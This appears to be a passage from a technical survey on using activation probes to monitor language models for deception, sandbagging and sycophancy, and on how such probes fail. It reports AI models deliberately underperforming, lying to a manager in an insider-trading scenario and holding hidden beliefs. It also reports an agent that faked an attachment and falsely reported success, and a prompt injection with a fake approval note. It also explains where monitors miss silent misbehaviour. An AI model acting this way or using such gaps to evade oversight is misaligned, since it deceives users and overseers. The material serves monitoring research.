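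*Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (2025) measured how much probes lose when the evidence disappears. Its three targets were sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the system prompt or admissions in the model's written reasoning. AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the setting. They also trained models to behave in these ways without putting the behaviour into words:

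| Target | AUROC with the textual evidence | AUROC on models that never state the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The probes did little better than guessing on the models that misbehaved without saying so. Training a model to misbehave silently also changes its activations, which may explain some of the drop. But an operator worried about hidden misbehavior would face both the changed activations and the lack of evidence in the text.

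A small drop after deletion is harder to interpret, because the remaining text may still give the answer away. The main dataset in the compliance audit included a field that gave the outcome of each case, such as a €725,000 fine for privacy violations. Removing it lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952. But the text baseline, a word-count classifier, still scored 0.896 without the field, because the case descriptions also revealed the label. The baseline therefore needs to be rerun after every deletion.

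### The truth probe that failed on negations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early and influential probe for truth. They ran 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and companies, through OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probe, a small neural network, read the model's activations at the last token of each statement. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about one subject. It did well enough to suggest that it had found a general representation of truth.

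In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe on the larger LLaMA 30B and got similar results. They then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies across three layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 50%.

| Training and test | Scientific facts | Companies |
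|---|---|---|
| Trained on other subjects, tested on original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Same training, tested on negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Training extended with the original statements and with negations from the other subject, tested on negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The extended training set contained the labeled statement "The earth orbits the sun" and hundreds of negated statements about another subject. The probe still did only a little better than guessing on the negation of the statement about the earth.

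A probe that ignored "not" entirely would get a negation wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. If the probe represented truth, its accuracy would stay near 82%. The observed accuracy of 37% to 41% is in between, which suggests that the probe had learned a mixture of cues that mostly depends on the subject and predicate of the sentence.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fitted the training labels just as well, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". Better data can rule out some of these. But a builder can label statements reliably only if their truth is easy to establish, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. The builder hopes to use the probe on statements that are neither widely believed nor easy to look up.

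Training without labels did not solve the problem. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a probe that is trained to give opposite scores to a statement and its negation, on the theory that a representation of truth would behave this way. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on their pairs, accuracy was 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had met its training goal by detecting the negation.

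Later work suggests that the training method caused the failure, not the lack of a truth signal. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) starts from the same failure and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

Negation is a useful control because it reverses the label while changing hardly any words. Paraphrasing changes many words but keeps the label. A probe that reads meaning should therefore reverse its score under negation and keep it under paraphrase. In some tasks, though, every change that alters the label also leaves a visible cue in the text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares correct problem contexts with versions that contain a planted error, and according to its footnotes, digits, units and length correlate with the label. To address this, the paper leaves one type of error out of training and tests on that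 type, so cues specific to the other types no longer help.

### Deleting the rule

The compliance audit also tested whether its probe used all of the relevant text. Each input contained a rule and a scenario, and the label recorded whether the scenario broke the rule. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. Whether this is a violation depends on both parts. The researchers altered the rule, refitted the probe each time and measured the average AUROC:

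| Input | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario alone | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Scenario with a rule from another area | 0.955 | not reported |
| Rule alone | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting the rule did not significantly lower the probe's performance in any of the 20 areas, and results on four more models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were almost the same. The probe detected scenarios that sounded like violations.

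This could be a fault in the dataset, since a probe can ignore the rule if the scenario alone predicts the label. The researchers wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. For example, one rule might require deletion within 90 days and the other retention for at least 90, while one company keeps the data for 400 days and the other for 30. Pairing each rule with each scenario gives four cases, two of them violations. Every rule and every scenario appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label by itself. A word-count classifier scored exactly 0.500.

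The original probe scored 0.50 to 0.54 on these cases. The best probe trained on them, a small neural network on Qwen3-8B, reached 0.670. Text monitors had the same weakness. Llama Guard scored about 0.5, as expected, because it does not receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to apply the operator's rule, scored 0.535. In a separate test, it correctly cited the position of the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct.

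An 8-billion-parameter model that had to answer in one token scored 0.507. When it could reason step by step, it scored 0.849 and got all four cases right in 74% of sets, compared with 6% by guessing. This result comes from only 40 sets, but it shows the task is solvable. If a small model needs several steps of written reasoning to compare the rule with the scenario, its activations at the end of the input may not contain the answer yet. A larger model might make the comparison in one pass, and a probe could then find the result. The audit did not run the crossed test on a model large enough to check this.

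### Planting a signal

When a probe scores near 0.5, the signal may be missing or the probe may be unable to detect it. Researchers can test the probe by adding a known signal to the activations while keeping the text the same. If the probe detects the added signal, it can't be doing so from the text alone.

Oldfield and colleagues modified the residual stream of Qwen3-14B two thirds of the way through the layers, at the token where the model gave its answer. They either added or subtracted a fixed random vector, choosing between the two at random. A monitor trained on the resulting activations could distinguish the two cases, although the conversation contained no clue to which was which.

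In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight open-weight models and asked each one whether anything had changed. The models' answers were no better than chance, with a pooled AUROC of 0.5007. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a linear probe detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Ferrara also retrained the probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and it was never as accurate.

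These experiments prove that a probe can detect something missing from the model's own account, but natural behaviour may not leave as clear a trace. A planted vector has the same direction every time, while a model that conceals a plan may represent the plan differently from one situation to the next, or in a form that is hard to separate from its other computations.

### Replaying the same conversation

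In 2026, Oldfield and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of monitors trained on a model's original runs with monitors trained on altered copies of those runs. They wanted to find out how much a monitor benefits from the exact computation behind an answer. Their labels record whether a hint or a planted instruction changed the model's answer.

The sycophancy task used online anecdotes whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answered A or B without writing out its reasoning. The model gave the suggested answer in every case that was kept. The tests covered four open-weight models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

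They compared the original run with three altered ones:

- Paraphrased: another model reworded the anecdote.
- Reformatted: the words stayed the same, but the whole exchange appeared inside a single user message.
- Replayed: the conversation kept its words and format, but followed a system prompt that described it as a copy of an earlier run.

Each monitor used small adapters rather than a linear probe. These switched on after the conversation ended, when the researchers appended a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" The adapters could draw on what the model had stored for every token at every layer. This avoids the risk of reading the wrong layer but, like prompted probing, requires extra processing after the answer.

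Two simpler baselines needed no trained monitor. One put the same question to the unmodified model. The other, the answer margin, compared the probabilities the model had given to A and B in the original run. A model that only narrowly preferred the suggested answer would probably have chosen differently without the hint. The AUROCs on the sycophancy task were:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
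|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased run | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Reformatted run | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replayed run | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run always scored highest, beating the strongest altered run by at most 0.014. That largest gain was on Qwen3-32B and removed roughly 30% of the remaining ranking errors. On Gemma 4 12B, the gain was about 0.004, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The intervals come from five reshuffles of the same data, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

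In the prompt-injection task, the model had to accept or reject a proposed change to a program. A planted note claimed that a human had already approved the change and told the model to accept it. The researchers could use only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted nearly everything or rejected nearly everything. On both models, the monitor scored about 0.01 higher on the original run than on the best altered run. The answer margin was much less dependable here. On Qwen3-14B it scored 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor on the original run. On Gemma 4 12B it scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the monitor.

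In 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test examples, rewording the anecdote changed the label, so the model's answer without the hint depended on the phrasing. Every method did worse on these examples. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor trained on original runs did best here on all four models, often with a much larger lead than on the full test set.

The original run also helped when the monitor saw only the conversation without the hint and had to predict whether adding it would change the answer, so its advantage doesn't depend on the monitor seeing the model respond to the hint.

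### Two readings of the evidence

All the trained monitors read activations, so the 0.014 gap does not measure how much activations add to the text. When the model processes a reformatted copy of a conversation, it may rebuild most of the same internal state, including anything a text monitor could never infer. In that case, the gap would be small because the state is easy to reproduce. Measuring what activations add would need an equally well-trained text monitor that saw the same conversations.

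The text baselines provide stronger evidence that activations add little on average. On the compliance data, word counts and tone explained most of the probe's success, and McKenzie and colleagues found that a prompted Llama-3.3-70B outperformed a probe on that same model's activations. An operator who wants to filter content can expect a probe to save money but detect little that a good text monitor misses.

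The argument for the opposite reading is that averages give little weight to the cases an operator cares about most. If 2 in every 100 deceptive answers contain no sign of deception in the text, a probe that caught both would raise recall by only two percentage points, but catching those answers could be the whole reason for using it. The examples in which phrasing changed the model's behaviour fit this pattern, but they are weak support. Each test set contained fewer than 175 of them, and they involve a model wavering between two moral judgements, which is quite different from a model concealing a plan.

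Tests closer to concealment have been less encouraging. In one, described earlier, probes fell to 0.57 on silent misbehaviour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse than on lies requested in a prompt. A judge that read the models' chains of thought held up better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the test's design, because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the chains of thought.

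So far, activations sometimes add information in hard cases, but nobody has shown that they reliably reveal an intention that leaves no trace in the text. A builder who claims that a probe does this for a particular target should report its recall on the positive cases that a strong text monitor misses, at a fixed false positive rate. These cases are hard to collect. If the text monitor has 90% recall, finding 60 of them takes about 600 positive examples.

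## A worked example: detecting deception in a 70-billion-parameter model

One of the best-studied deception probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They built it for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using logistic regression on a single layer's activations. Other researchers have since rebuilt it, changed its training data and tried the method on other models.

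### Data and training

The training data is a published set of 306 pairs called Instructed-Pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same true statement, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale", presented as if the model had written it. In one half, the user has just told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. In the other, the user has told it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The method has five steps:

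1. Run every example through the model and save the residual stream after layer 22 of 80, for each token of the statement except the last five, which could give away whether it is true.
2. Rescale each of the 8,192 entries to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data, so that entries with naturally large values don't dominate.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before the statement.
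4. Score a new reply by averaging over its tokens.
5. Run ordinary chat replies through the probe and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them.

The regression in step 3 is regularised, which means that training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₈₁₉₂²),

with λ set to 10. With 8,192 weights and only 612 training examples, the penalty matters. It favours probes that draw a little on many entries over those that rely heavily on a few.

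Every statement in the training data is true and the model wrote none of them, so the data contains no examples of lying. Each label records only which instruction the model had read. The builders hoped that an instruction to be dishonest would put the model in the same internal state as deciding to deceive.

When Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they used 1,000 replies from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, for step 5. The threshold therefore depends on the ten highest-scoring replies, and the true false positive rate on this kind of chat could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

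### Results on three scenarios

In the role-play test, the model plays characters who may lie. The rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies at the 1% threshold. Casademunt and colleagues say these figures match the original results.

In the insider-trading test, the model acts as a trading bot for a company and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager later asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or lie. In the third scenario, the model deliberately underperforms on a test of its capabilities. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in both scenarios.

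These are impressive results for a probe trained on statements about topics such as whales. But the AUROC compares the deceptive replies with honest replies in the same scenario, while the recall depends on a threshold set with ordinary chat. The 1% false positive rate therefore applies to ordinary chat, and the rate for honest trading bots could be different.

### False alarms on honest replies

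The original probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues attribute this partly to spurious correlations and partly to how the probe combines token scores. They also describe later work where similar probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play. One researcher concluded that classifiers based on similar data mostly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

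A probe trained with the same instructions on the smaller Gemma 2 9B made a similar mistake. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Another probe, trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the facts, correctly scored the answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe may react to a mismatch between the answer and the role, which would lead it to flag truthful answers when the role calls for a lie.

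Bilal Chughtai, who helped build the original probe, has since joined Smith and colleagues in arguing that researchers cannot yet test whether any method detects strategic deception. If they are right, the results above do not show that the probe is ready to guard against a scheming model, however high its scores.

### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, factual statements, layers and selections of tokens, then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice. The instructions accounted for 70.6%, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. They repeated this analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, where the instructions accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%.

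They then wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. For concealment, the dishonest instruction tells the model to hide the source of its information or leave out relevant context. For Gemma 2 9B, the table compares the default instructions with the best of the 16 pairs on each dataset.

| Test data | Default instructions | Best of 16 pairs |
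|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average over ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default instructions transferred poorly. On lies about known facts, the probe scored honest replies higher than deceptive ones more often than not. No single alternative solved the problem, and the one that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721.

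The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each dataset using results from that same dataset. To see how much of the gain was due to luck, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but the expected gain is smaller than the gain in the table.

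An operator doesn't have labelled test data for a kind of deception that hasn't occurred yet, so they would have to choose a probe from a description of the threat. To test this, the researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The probe with the matching description ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with 3 expected by chance, and beat the default on 12. However, these datasets again came from telling the model to deceive in a particular way. The results show that a probe can detect a reworded version of its own instruction, which is easier than detecting deception that nobody requested.

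Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, picked up much the same signal, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between their scores. When the researchers instead trained probes on part of each test dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore separated honest from deceptive replies within almost every dataset, but the direction that separated them varied between datasets and may partly have reflected quirks of each one.

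All these tests of targeted probes used the 9B model. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions matter just as much, but the researchers did not test whether matching them to the threat raises accuracy.

### A pirate voice and a change of layer

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained similar probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the model wrote its own answers. The probe read the last token. On new questions of the same kind, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size.

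The probes did much worse on other kinds of deception. Each row of the table is a probe on the 27B model, and the columns show its AUROC on each test set.

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An operator who trusted the probe with an AUROC of 0.15 would mostly review honest replies and miss the lies.

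Kumar also concludes that deception cannot be a single direction in the activations. The transfer results support this, but a comparison of two probes on the 27B model is weaker evidence. A probe that read only the direction in which the activations varied most had an AUROC of 0.67, while one that read the top five such directions reached 0.99. Because a logistic regression on five directions combines them into one, the comparison shows only that honesty is not what varies most in the data. The probes also don't seem to be just measuring how uncertain the model is about its next word, since removing that information lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

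The probes did much worse when Kumar told the models to answer in a particular style, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 on the 4B model and 0.49 on the 27B model. Probes appeared to be more fragile on larger models, perhaps because those models follow instructions about style more faithfully. Kumar then added examples in four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe averaged 0.983 on the 27B model, which the paper presents as evidence that varied training data solves the problem.

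But the new experiment also used a different layer. Separating the two changes gives these AUROCs for the 27B model on the four styles absent from training:

| Style | Original data, layer 27 | Original data, layer 34 | Four styles added, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Childlike | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slang | 0.48 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sarcastic | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
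| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Moving the probe to layer 34 recovered nearly nine-tenths of the lost accuracy without new training data. Probes at both layers had scored almost perfectly on answers in a neutral style, so validating only on such answers could not have shown which layer was better. Builders can avoid this problem with little extra work by including several styles in the validation set. The comparison also weakens the case that larger models are inherently harder to probe, since the collapse at 27B was mostly due to the choice of layer.

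### Models that withhold facts

In the tests so far, a researcher told the model to lie or gave it a story that gave it a reason to lie. Casademunt and colleagues looked for falsehoods that models produce without such prompting. Models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about subjects such as Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. They sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to have learned facts that they were also trained not to state.

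The researchers tested this on two open-weight Qwen models. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning did not supply those facts, so the model must already have contained them.

They then trained probes on Instructed-Pairs and applied them to the models' normal answers. They chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by using ten development questions on censored subjects, so the probes had some help. For the larger model, Qwen3-32B, the chosen wording assigned it the role of giving either accurate or false information, with no mention of an honest person. As before, the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on Alpaca. On the 90 test questions, the probes and two text monitors flagged these shares of answers:

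| Monitor | Qwen3-32B, false | Qwen3-32B, truthful | Qwen3-VL-8B, false | Qwen3-VL-8B, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |
| The same model, asked to check the answer | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to check the answer | 90% | 6% | 99% | 7% |

On Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 43% of truthful answers, although its threshold was meant to flag only 1%. It may be reacting partly to the topics, since the model is usually untruthful about them. The censored model was a better monitor than the probe when it judged its own answer as if another model had written it.

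The probe looks much better on the 8B model, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the percentages for truthful answers match multiples of 1/31, so there were probably only 31 such answers, which would make the 3% a single false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. The test also leaves out partly right answers, which would be the hardest to classify.

With a threshold set on ordinary chat, the probe wrongly flagged at least 9% of the 8B model's honest role-play replies. This can be inferred because the probe caught 90% of the deceptive replies at that threshold, but its AUROC was only 0.817. If it had flagged just 1% of the honest replies, its AUROC would have been at least 0.89.

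The researchers tried getting honest answers from larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but did not probe them.

### Instructed and chosen deception

A probe trained on Instructed-Pairs learns to recognise the effect of an instruction to be dishonest. Operators are more worried about a model that chooses to mislead them. Researchers disagree about whether instructed and chosen deception involve the same internal state.

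Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect intent, but their results don't distinguish intent from the instruction the model was given. Changing the instructions made a large difference to accuracy, while changing the subject of the statements made very little. A probe that ignored content and responded to the model's purpose would produce this pattern, but so would one that only detected the instruction, because the instructions also determine the labels.

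Kumar found more direct evidence. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe detected these examples as well as it did the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 on the 27B model. So it detects something about being under a dishonest instruction, whether or not the model lies. Kumar thinks this is more likely to be a trace of the prompt than an intention to deceive, but does not rule out an intention. It is unclear why the model answered correctly. It may still have intended to deceive if it tried to give a false answer and got the facts wrong, but if it ignored the instruction, the probe must have detected something other than an intention to deceive.

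The role-play problem described earlier also affects the insider-trading test. Smith and colleagues point out that its prompt gives the model a name and an elaborate persona, so a model that lies to its manager may only be playing a dishonest trader.

In another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong answer counts as deception. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user is unlikely to admit this. It seems more likely that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and complying with the demand for a letter.

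One experiment suggests that the two states have something in common. Casademunt and colleagues took the average difference between the honest and dishonest activations in Instructed-Pairs and added it to Qwen3-32B's activations while it answered questions on censored subjects. Over ten answers per question, the share of facts it got right rose from 69% to 85%, and the share it contradicted fell from 22% to 10%. A direction learned from instructed dishonesty therefore also affected falsehoods that no prompt had requested. But removing a direction associated with refusals worked equally well, and even filling the prompt with unrelated conversations made answers more honest. The added vector may therefore have only disrupted the effects of the model's censorship training, and the censored answers may be more automatic than chosen.

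Several kinds of evidence could help to decide the question:

- Separate the instruction from the behaviour. Researchers would need four groups of replies: lies and truthful answers from models told to lie, and lies and truthful answers from models not told to lie. A probe for deception should distinguish lies from truthful answers within each pair. Kumar's probe failed to do so for models told to lie.
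- Change what lying would achieve. Suppose the trading bot's manager mentions having already seen the message with the tip. A model that lies to avoid being caught now has a reason to confess, while one that is acting out a script may carry on. If the model's behaviour changes in the way a strategy would predict, and the probe's score changes with it, the case for intention becomes stronger.
- Compare words with actions. In a conversation, it is often unclear which of two contradictory statements the model believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, which act as well as talk. An agent that deletes a file and then denies it gives better evidence of what it knew.
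- Collect deception that no system prompt induced. Kumar considers this necessary for a definitive test. However, such examples are hard to label because there are more possible explanations for them, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

Even a good result on all four would be evidence only about the cases tested.

### Using a probe without settling the dispute

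An operator may not need to know whether the model intends to deceive. Kumar suggests using such a probe to flag models that are working under deceptive instructions, even when the answer is correct. That could be useful to a company that hosts an open-weight model for many customers, some of whom may tell it to mislead their users, because the company wants to detect the effect of those instructions. A text monitor that reads the system prompt could probably do the same, but it would cost more to run.

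Smith and colleagues argue that a detector of known falsehoods, the alternative target discussed earlier, would also catch strategic deception, because strategic deception involves making a false claim. This argument holds for outright lies but not for misleading omissions. They also see value in training a detector for a concrete behaviour of current models, such as altering a test so that a program passes. Such behaviour is probably a habit from training, and detecting it would provide little evidence about strategic deception, but the detector would still be useful to the operator.

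*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. It labels a report deceptive if it misleads the user about what happened, whatever the agent intended. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the label's original filename, sent it to the friend, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

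A language model labeled the reports by comparing them with records of what each agent had seen and done. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained linear probes on its activations. Most of the agents were other models, many of them closed, so the probes could detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash inferred from the transcript, not the deceiver's intentions.

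For explicit false claims, the AUROC was 0.979, higher than the original probe's score on role-play. But the probe caught only 18.9% of these claims at a 1% false positive rate and 56.8% at 2%, so some honest reports evidently scored higher than most of the false ones. The two percentages match 7/37 and 21/37, so the test may have included as few as 37 false claims, and the recall at a 1% false positive rate could plausibly be between 8% and 35%.

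A probe like this could still serve as the first stage of a cascade, with a stronger monitor checking the reports the probe flags against the records. Smith and colleagues set a higher standard for disruptive responses such as pausing deployment, especially when nothing in the model's behaviour confirms the alarm. Before responding that way, the operator would need evidence that the detector works on strategic deception itself.

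## Keeping a probe valid when the model changes

A builder fits a probe's direction w, bias b and threshold to the activations of one version of a model. The developer may then release a new version, or the operator may fine-tune the model or compress its weights to save memory. The changed model computes different activations for the same text, but the probe still applies the old w, b and threshold to them.

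Two models trained separately can store the same information in unrelated directions. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, the probes did no better than chance. An updated model starts from the old model's weights, so the two usually differ less. The update can still rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless text, or shift or stretch all the activations.

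### How a shift spoils the threshold

Suppose a probe on a model of width 2 has w = (1, 2), b = −4 and a threshold of 3. An update adds (0.5, 1) to every activation, which raises every score by 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5.

| Exchange | Old activation | Old score | New activation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) | −1 | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 0 | (2.5, 2) | 2.5 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 1 | (1.5, 3) | 3.5 |
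| Harmless | (3, 1.5) | 2 | (3.5, 2.5) | 4.5 |
| Harmful | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | (1, 3.5) | 4 |
| Harmful | (2, 3) | 4 | (2.5, 4) | 6.5 |
| Harmful | (4, 3) | 6 | (4.5, 4) | 8.5 |

The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 11/12, or 0.917. But the false positive rate rises from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. A shift in the opposite direction would lower every score, and the probe would miss harmful exchanges instead. A shift of (2, −1) would have no effect, because it adds 2 − 2 = 0 to the score.

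Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to shifts in a probe's scores. If scores on harmless text follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An upward shift of one standard deviation raises the false positive rate to about 9%, nine times the target. The same shift raises a 5% rate to 26%, about five times the target.

### Sixteen public updates

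Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how probes built for one model perform on its updated version, using released models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, chose the layer on the old model, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probe and threshold on the new model.

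The first group of nine tests covered seven model updates, two of which were also tested on a second dataset. Six of the updates were from a base model, which only continues text, to its instruction-tuned chat version, and one was from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The other nine tests covered new versions of chat models and single steps of their training. Of the six examples below, the first four use a safety dataset called Aegis 2.0 and the last two use WildGuardMix.

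| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2.2 | 41%, 54% | 0.917, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
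| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |

On the first Mistral update, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio of 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of these two averages because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests and two of the other nine. Recall also rose in all ten of those tests, so an operator who tracked only recall would have thought the probe had improved. In one test, the second Mistral update in the table, the false positive rate fell by more than half and the probe missed most of the attacks. The results don't show that later updates are safer, because the two groups differ in prompt format as well as in the kind of update. In the first group, both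 models read raw prompts, while chat models in the second read prompts in their usual chat format.

After the first Mistral update, the probe flagged many more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The XSTest prompt set includes such requests, such as how to kill a Python process. At a middle layer, the probe flagged 48% of the set's 250 safe prompts, up from 5% before the update.

Most of the change in the false positive rate came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. In the second group, the new average and spread accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had changed by more than that factor, the average and spread together accounted for the new rate in 17, while the average alone did so in 9. So updates often stretch or compress the scores as well as shifting them.

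Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. The false positive rate was off by a typical factor of about 1.5 after training on Alpaca's everyday instructions, and by roughly 5 to 10 after training on safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Longer training did not produce larger errors, and the largest came after only 25 steps. They did only one training run on each kind of data, so the exact factors may not be reliable.

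### Which repairs worked

None of the repairs in the table needs new labels for harmful prompts. The last column gives the false positive rate across the first nine tests, as a multiple of the 1% target.

| Repair | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Score 1,000 known harmless prompts on the new model and flag the top 1% | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Match percentiles | Keep the threshold at the same percentile of live traffic | 0.98 to 1.09 |
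| Restandardise | Recompute the averages and spreads that the probe uses to rescale activations, from live traffic | 4.7 to 24 |
| Realign | Fit a matrix that maps new activations back to the old ones | Off by a factor of over 1.5 in 6 or 9 tests, depending on the matrix |

Restandardising failed because the original averages came from data that was half harmful. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so subtracting its average makes ordinary prompts look more harmful than they are. Matching percentiles worked only while the share of harmful traffic stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the threshold rose with it, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

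Resetting the threshold was the most reliable fix, but it restores only the false positive rate. After the first Mistral update, recall on Aegis 2.0 was 35% at the new threshold, down from 40% on the old model.

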